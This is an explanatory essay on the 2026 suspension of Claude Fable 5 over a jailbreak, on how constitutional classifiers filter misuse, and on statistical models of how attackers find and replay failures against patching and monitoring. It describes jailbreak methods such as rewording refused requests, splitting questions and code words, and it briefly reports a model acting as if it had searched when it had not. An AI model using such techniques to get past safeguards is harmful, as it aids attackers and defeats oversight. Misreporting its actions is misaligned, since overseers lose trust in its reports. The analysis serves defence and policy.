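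Anthropic received the government's order on the afternoon of 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they lived and including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

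### What the jailbreak did

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had found the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the White House's report on it at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes her description of it to The Atlantic. Fable refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security issues, but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. They then carried out further steps by hand. Moussouris, who said that Anthropic was not paying her, thought this was just "the model working as intended".

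On 12 June, Anthropic described a demonstration that had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. By 30 June, it had confirmed the more serious finding that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

That is good evidence that these answers gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a jailbreak tried only on easy code might also work on hard code. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set its new models apart, but it was judging its own product. It reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards before and after the patch, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

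### The case for the order

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, so the reasons given here come from press reports. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists a warning from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, fears about cybersecurity, and concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks.

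Stolen access to Mythos 5 and a jailbreak of Fable are separate problems. Anyone who got into Mythos 5 would hardly have needed a jailbreak, because Anthropic had already lifted that model's restrictions on hacking. The remedy for stolen access is tighter control over who can log in, which an export control at least addresses. It does much less about a jailbreak of Fable, since an American attacker can replay the jailbreak as easily as a foreign attacker can.

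Still, officials had a reasonable case about the jailbreak too. In April, Anthropic had judged a model with similar abilities too dangerous for general release. It released Fable because it trusted its new filters, and within days the government received a report of a way around them. Nobody could yet be sure how far the technique extended, and anyone who learned it could use it immediately. A pause of a few weeks would inconvenience customers, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid can't be undone. On this view, a developer that knows of a jailbreak should fix it before offering the model to the public. Anthropic had a fix ready in 18 days, which makes this look practical.

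The assumption that the jailbreak unlocked something dangerous is weak. The pause also harmed security, because people who were using the models to find and repair vulnerabilities lost access to them too.

### A request that attackers and defenders both make

Willison also quotes a security argument against treating the Amazon finding as a jailbreak. Defenders need a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm it works. The testers' prompts succeeded because they asked for this kind of work, so a developer could not block them without making the model worse at repairing software.

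The error here is irreducible because an attacker looking for weaknesses can send the same request as a developer repairing them. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 such requests comes from an attacker, blocking them all stops one attacker and turns away 999 developers. Vetting senders can help tell attackers from developers.

The argument doesn't settle everything. Code that exploits a vulnerability is easier to recognise as risky than a request to repair one, although defenders write such code too, to prove that a flaw is real. Fable had also refused the plain request for a security review, so the reworded request got past a restriction that Anthropic had chosen to impose, which was a failure by the filter's own rule. Anthropic replies that it deliberately made the rule broad, so that breaking it usually does no harm.

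### Fixing one failure and having none

Fixing "the jailbreak" and making Fable safe from jailbreaks are very different demands, though people on both sides often spoke as if they were the same.

A developer can patch a known failure, then check the fix by resending the prompt that caused it. Anthropic's patch was a new classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

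The 99% figure doesn't show whether the classifier misses attempts at random or always misses the same few wordings, which an attacker could find once and share with others.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. One such patch may be a minor nuisance, but a developer that patched every minor jailbreak this way would gradually make the model useless for programming. If each patch blocked another 0.1% of harmless coding requests, with no overlap, 50 patches would block 5%.

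A standard of no failures covers every input that anyone might send, so a developer can't confirm by testing that a model meets it. Anthropic objected to this standard in its statement of 12 June. It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same rule to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. It suspected that no developer could currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

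Independent researchers have given a reason to agree. Developers train models to resist known attacks and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, quoted in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, compares this to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and such a list is never complete.

The government settled for a patch for the known failure and promises about future ones, rather than insisting on zero failures. Anthropic agreed to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, to notify them of significant jailbreaks, and to let them test the resulting fixes. In the post announcing the settlement, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to make any model fully robust and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks in Fable.

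### How the filters work

Fable's filters extend classifiers that Anthropic had been running for some time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the basic design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid. It might allow questions about household chemicals and forbid questions about making nerve gas. A language model uses the list to write many example prompts and answers, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer trains two classifiers on the results.

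One classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that looks harmless and produces a harmful answer that also looks harmless.

In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

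Anthropic also offered people up to $15,000 for a jailbreak of the system that worked on all ten forbidden questions, and nobody won the full prize in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. But the system they attacked was an early prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would hold up. When Anthropic put a more practical version online for about a week in February 2025, four participants got through all eight of its levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

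*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that evaluates the prompt and answer together. Attackers had learned to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code words, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked suspicious by itself. In the newer system, a light check based on the model's internal signals covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier. This arrangement uses about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that checks every exchange, and it refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over 1,700 hours of attacks revealed one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

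Fable's filters interrupt far more often than that. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, about 1% of conversations with 20 exchanges would contain a refusal, whereas Anthropic put the figure for Fable at just under 5% of sessions. The difference is partly because Fable's filters cover more subjects, including most questions about biology and chemistry, and partly because their safety margin is unusually large. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that shifts their output slightly lets through only those requests and not the dangerous ones. Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the disruption to users, who still get an answer from a capable model.

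### Why a universal jailbreak is the worst kind to replay

After the settlement, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by how much they unlock. This table's last column adds what a second person gains by reusing each kind.

| Kind of jailbreak | What it unlocks | What reuse adds |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful | Almost nothing |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | The same kind of help for another attacker |
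| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Help with whatever the new user wants |

In most of the earlier examples, replay repeats a single mistake. A forger whose picture fooled a detector can get it approved again, but that doesn't help with a different picture. A universal jailbreak is more like a template, and anyone who copies it can fill in a new question. An attacker only has to find it once, and every later use can do new damage.

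Suppose a cyberattack needs forbidden help at 20 steps, and finding a narrow jailbreak for each step takes 50 hours. Finding all 20 takes an attacker 1,000 hours and gives the operator many chances to notice. If a universal jailbreak that works at every step takes 200 hours to find, the whole attack takes 200 hours, and the next attacker can skip the search by using a copy.

Anthropic therefore tries to keep jailbreaks narrow, or to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect them before people use them widely. Before the launch, testers in an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of Fable in over 1,000 hours. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours of similar effort, or one every 330 hours, which is not much work for a criminal group or a foreign state. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal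 jailbreak in a short initial test.

In another test, an outside partner replayed 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques against Fable. The partner sent harmful hacking requests with and without these techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. Each request was a single message, however, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who work up to a request over a long conversation.

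### A scale for severity

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
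- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can get hold of it.

The last two largely measure the danger of replay. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try has a high q, and attackers can use one that is already online without having to discover it themselves.

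On this scale, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. It would score high on discoverability, because its wording was so simple that many people could have found it by accident, and The Atlantic's article made it public. Its overall importance depends on how the framework combines the criteria. If the scores are multiplied, the near-zero gain would make the jailbreak unimportant, but if they are added, it might still matter because it is so easy to find.

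A scale like this shifts the policy question from preventing every jailbreak to limiting risk. A regulator that demands zero failures can act on any jailbreak, even one that reveals nothing new. To limit risk instead, it has to decide how much harm to tolerate and trust someone's estimate of that harm. In June, the first detailed estimate came from Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale. The company has promised to let government testers examine its safeguards before release, which should make later estimates easier to believe.

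### A fix that may not have lasted

A later complaint is about the more modest demand that a developer fix the failures it knows about. In July 2026 a security researcher, whom AInauten (2026) identifies as Kuszmar, published an account of jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of 5 December, two of the seven techniques worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

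A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, Kuszmar tried one of them again, and the same prompts still worked on Claude. Kuszmar says the company did not answer emails about it, and argues that even the most basic blocklist would have stopped the attack. The technique, called Inception, may be much older than the July article. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described a jailbreak of that name in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) and listed Claude among the affected services.

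This is one person's account of a retest, without a count of successful attempts. It is also not evidence that Fable's hacking filters failed, because the answers iGuRu.gr describes from the original study were about petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. Anthropic may have blocked the technique in its July models and lost the fix in a later one, a known risk when a developer replaces its models often. It may also have blocked the technique for only some subjects.

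If the account is accurate, it is more embarrassing for Anthropic than the Amazon report was. In June, Anthropic could fairly answer that nobody can prevent every jailbreak. That defence doesn't cover a prompt it had received, examined and marked as resolved, because resending a stored prompt to each new model is about the easiest safety test there is. At the settlement, Anthropic had promised that a team would watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it had opened a programme for reporting Fable jailbreaks that involve hacking. Neither measure helps much unless Anthropic also keeps testing its models against the reports it has closed.

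### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

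The pause is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic will wait at least six weeks before training its next model, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

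In June Anthropic fought an order to withdraw a model over one jailbreak, and five months later it was holding models back by choice. These positions are compatible, because even in June the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. That standard gets stricter as models become more dangerous, but it does not require perfection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small.

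Filters can improve by missing fewer attacks or by blocking fewer harmless requests, and Fable's patch improved one but worsened the other. Customers and officials may therefore disagree about when the filters are good enough to end the pause. The pause also covers only new models, so anyone with a working jailbreak for a model already on sale can keep using it until Anthropic finds and patches the jailbreak.

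## What a nonzero error rate means for a large deployment

Even the best models of late 2026 get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The average for the same five models was 86%.

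These figures probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The exam is better evidence of whether failures repeat. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

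The scores also suggest that making a model more careful can make its remaining failures easier to replay. At a low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 5.1% of single tries wrong and would get four tries in a row wrong on 2.1% of questions, so after one wrong answer, the chance that the next three were also wrong was about 40%. At its highest setting, it got 2.2% of single tries wrong, but the figure for four in a row was still 2.1%, so that chance rose to about 95%. The extra reasoning removed most of the occasional mistakes and left the repeatable ones, so the error rate r fell by more than half while the repeatability q rose.

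Models from different companies often failed on the same question. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one question about spatial reasoning, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The models gave only 11 wrong answers in total to the other three questions in its group. An attacker could find such a failure on one company's model and use it on another's, but would have to copy the question closely, since changing its details usually made the failure disappear.

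An error rate for everyday use has to be measured in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke various rules in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. For every 100,000 answers, an automatic grader flagged about 110 for sexual content, 39 for hate, 4.6 for extremism and 3.7 for self-harm. At a billion answers a day, even the lowest of these rates would mean 37,000 flagged answers a day.

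Williams and colleagues forecast such rates before a release by having the new model write the next answer in old conversations, then counting the failures. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured, though one was 21 times too low. The method can't reliably reveal very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

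### Forecasting failures too rare to test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from much smaller tests. Every query has some probability p of producing the forbidden answer, even if it produced a harmless one in the test. Attackers who find the query and send it repeatedly will get the forbidden answer about a fraction p of the time. A forecast of the highest p among a million queries therefore predicts how reliably attackers could reproduce the best failure they found by trying that many.

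The method works as follows:

1. Estimate p for each query in a sample of, for example, 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for queries that fail more often.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. About one query in n exceeds this score, so it predicts the worst case among n queries.

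The straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts that it will shrink by a third again for each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries | How often the worst one works |
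|---|---|
| 100 | once in 1,000,000 tries |
| 1,000 | once in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | once in 460 |
| 100,000 | once in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | once in 15 |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But attackers who tried a million queries could expect to find one that works about 1 in 15 times it is sent, which is often enough to make it worth sharing.

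The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest values of many different random quantities follow one of three distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight at the high end. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect failure scores to follow this distribution, but the main support is that their forecasts often work.

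The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000.

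The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because the developer may release a model that should have stayed in testing.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The researchers tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. A service that handles billions of queries would require extrapolating much further, unless its developer started with a very large sample.

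Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast may be far too low if the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query, because the line then describes only the common kinds. They used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the worst-case probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In an example chosen to show a large error, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast. A new jailbreak technique is one such kind of query, since no sample can include it before somebody invents it.

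Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial tests. On the toxic prompts, it cut the error by a factor of about three when they allowed only small changes to the model.

Estimating p may also require tens of thousands of answers if a query works only once in 10,000 tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

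Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective wording. A developer who tests only one wording may badly underestimate how easily attackers can get a harmful answer.

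### One model for all five defences

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It shows how abstention, randomness, rate limits, monitoring and patching affect the same attack.

Suppose attackers have A accounts that each send L queries a day, and each query finds a failure with probability r. As soon as one account finds a failure, all of them start resending it, and each copy works with probability q. After T days, the developer patches the failure completely, and the attackers start a new search.

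The search takes D = 1/(rAL) days on average, so a full cycle takes D + T days, and the attackers spend T of those days replaying. In the long run, the share of their queries that are successful replays is

q × T/(D + T) = q × x/(1 + x), where x = T/D = rALT

The quantity x compares how long a failure stays usable with how long it takes to find. Unlike in Goodfellow's formula for an image classifier, the average search time gives the right answer here, because short and long searches balance out over many cycles.

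Suppose r is one in a million, T is two days, and q is 0.3, about the rate at which Hughes and colleagues' successful text jailbreaks worked again. Suppose also that the attackers send 100,000 queries a day, for example from 2,000 accounts with a cap of 50 each. Then x is 0.2, and the search takes ten days on average. In a typical 12-day cycle, the attackers search for ten days and then get 30,000 successes a day for two days. That averages 5,000 successes a day, or 5% of their queries. Without replay, the same number of queries would succeed about once every ten days.

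Each row of this table halves one quantity and leaves the others unchanged, except for the last, which halves all five.

| Quantity halved | Defence | Share of queries that succeed | Successes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0% | 5,000 |
| r | Abstention | 2.7% | 2,700 |
| q | Randomness | 2.5% | 2,500 |
| L | Rate limits | 2.7% | 1,400 |
| A | Monitoring, through bans | 2.7% | 1,400 |
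| T | Monitoring, through faster detection, or faster patching | 2.7% | 2,700 |
| All five | All five | 0.19% | 46 |

Halving r or T reduces the share by slightly less than half. A lower r makes attackers spend more of their time searching, and a lower T leaves them less time to use what they find. Halving L or A reduces the share by the same amount but also halves the number of queries, so attackers get about a quarter as many successes. Using all five defences together cuts the number of successes by a factor of more than 100.

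The table doesn't show how hard each halving would be. Attackers can easily replace banned accounts, so halving A may not last. Some defences also belong in more than one row. An abstention rule that recognises repeated inputs, such as Goodfellow's memorising classifier, lowers q instead of r.

The starting value of r also matters. If r were one in 10,000, the attackers would find a failure in under three hours, and 28.6% of their queries would succeed. Halving r would reduce this only to 27.3%, because they would still spend nearly all their time replaying. Halving q would reduce it to 14.3%. A developer whose model fails this often therefore gains little from modest improvements in accuracy or patching speed, and much more from making known failures less repeatable.

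### The same model with more attackers

A popular service attracts more attackers than an obscure one, even if both use the same model. The next table uses the same r, q and T as before and changes only the number of queries the attackers send.

| Attackers' queries per day | Average search | Share that succeed | Successes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 days | 0.06% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 0.59% | 59 |
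| 100,000 | 10 days | 5% | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | 20% | 200,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries a day multiplies the successes by almost 100, because the attackers find failures ten times as quickly and send ten times as many copies. While x is small, there are roughly qrT(AL)² successes a day, so successes grow with the square of the number of queries. The growth slows once the attackers spend most of their time replaying.

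An error rate that causes almost no trouble in a small trial can cause a great deal in a large deployment. If a service attracts ten times as many attackers, its developer must make the error rate ten times lower or patch failures ten times faster to keep the share of successful queries the same. Even then, ten times as many queries succeed.

This growth depends on attackers sharing what they find. Ten groups that each sent 10,000 queries a day without sharing failures with each other would get about 590 successes a day in total, while a single group sending all 100,000 queries would get 5,000.

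### Where the model breaks

The largest gap is that attackers may find failures elsewhere. If they search on a private copy of the model, or on another company's model that shares the failure, D is effectively zero and the share of successful queries rises to q. In the example, that is 30%, or 30,000 successes a day. Attackers who arrive with 100 separate failures, each usable for two days, can continue for 200 days. Patching each failure in one day instead of two would shorten this to 100 days, but wouldn't reduce the number of successes per day during that time.

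Another assumption in the model is that a patch leaves r unchanged, but changing an AI system can create new failures. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, Williams and colleagues found that flagged hate rose from 11 to 38 per 100,000 answers, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20. GPT-5.1 also introduced a new kind of failure, in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replacing a whole model is a larger change than a typical patch, but a patch carries a similar risk. If a developer halved T by rushing patches that doubled r, x would stay the same and attackers would do just as well as before.

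The model also doesn't account for attackers learning as they search. With r at one in a million, a search takes a million queries on average. Someone who notices which wordings get partial answers and builds on them may need far fewer. If learning cut the search to 10,000 queries, the attackers would need less than three hours, and 28.6% of their queries would succeed. A developer who measures r with random queries would not anticipate this.

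T depends partly on how the attackers behave. Suppose a monitor detects one success in 10,000, and a patch then takes a day. Attackers who get 30,000 successes a day are detected in about eight hours, so T is around 1.3 days. A group that sends only 1,000 queries a day gets 300 successes a day once it has a failure, and detection takes 33 days on average. Over the long run, that group gets about ten successes a day instead of the 0.6 in the table, so small groups can do better than the model predicts.

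### Harms that need many successes, and harms that need one

For a spammer, a single delivered message is worth almost nothing, so the share of successful queries is the right thing to measure. The developer can therefore make spamming unprofitable without stopping every message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each success earns the spammer one cent and that replacing banned accounts costs $20 a day. With 5,000 successes a day, the spammer earns $50, which is more than enough to cover the costs. If patching takes half as long, the income falls to $27, which still covers them. If the developer halves the rate limit instead, the income falls to $14, which doesn't, so the spammer has no reason to continue.

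To cause some harms, a person needs a long series of answers from the model, such as help with a difficult technical project. In the worked model, attackers have a usable failure for two days out of every 12, so a project that needs 20 days of access would take about 120 days. Halving T, the time each failure stays usable, would stretch it to about 220 days. Patching can't guarantee that such a project fails, but the delay might make many people give up.

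*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed calculation for this kind of harm. A hypothetical developer pays testers to get around the safeguards and records how long they take to obtain each harmful answer. The developer adds the time that banned users would need to open new accounts, then compares the total with how long novices would be willing to spend.

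Suppose a project would take a novice 60 days with an unrestricted model, and the safeguards add 80 days of looking for jailbreaks. A novice who gives up after 100 days won't finish. But if someone else publishes a universal jailbreak, the novice no longer needs the extra 80 days and can finish.

Clymer and colleagues simulated such a jailbreak appearing and the safeguards failing completely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because people needed time to complete their projects. A developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. The researchers stress that the numbers in their model are highly uncertain. They also say that such an argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen faster than a developer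 can respond.

Where one success is enough, the share of successful queries is of little use to the developer. The important quantity is the time attackers take to get that success, which depends on r, A and L. The chance that they get it within H days is 1 − (1 − r)^(ALH), which comes to 95% within a month in the worked example. Patching comes too late to change this chance, and a low q does not help if the first success has already done the damage.

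The next table assumes that the attackers send 100,000 queries a day for a year. Its last column shows how many random test queries a model would have to pass without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most r.

| Error rate r | Chance of at least one success in a year | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | almost 100% | 3 million |
| One in 100 million | 31% | 300 million |
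| One in a billion | 3.6% | 3 billion |
| One in 10 billion | 0.4% | 30 billion |

Few developers could run billions of tests before a release, so most would have to rely on forecasts, which have missed rare kinds of input. A demand for zero jailbreaks is easiest to understand for harms like these.

Faster patching still helps if a harmless hobbyist finds and publishes the jailbreak, and a dangerous person comes across it only after the patch.

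A developer can also try to limit the harm that a single successful attack can do. For example, if an AI agent needs a person's approval before it sends money or deletes files, that person can prevent a loss if they notice that a malicious web page has misled the agent. Other protections are outside the developer's control. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that an attacker who gets a forbidden answer has fewer weaknesses to exploit.
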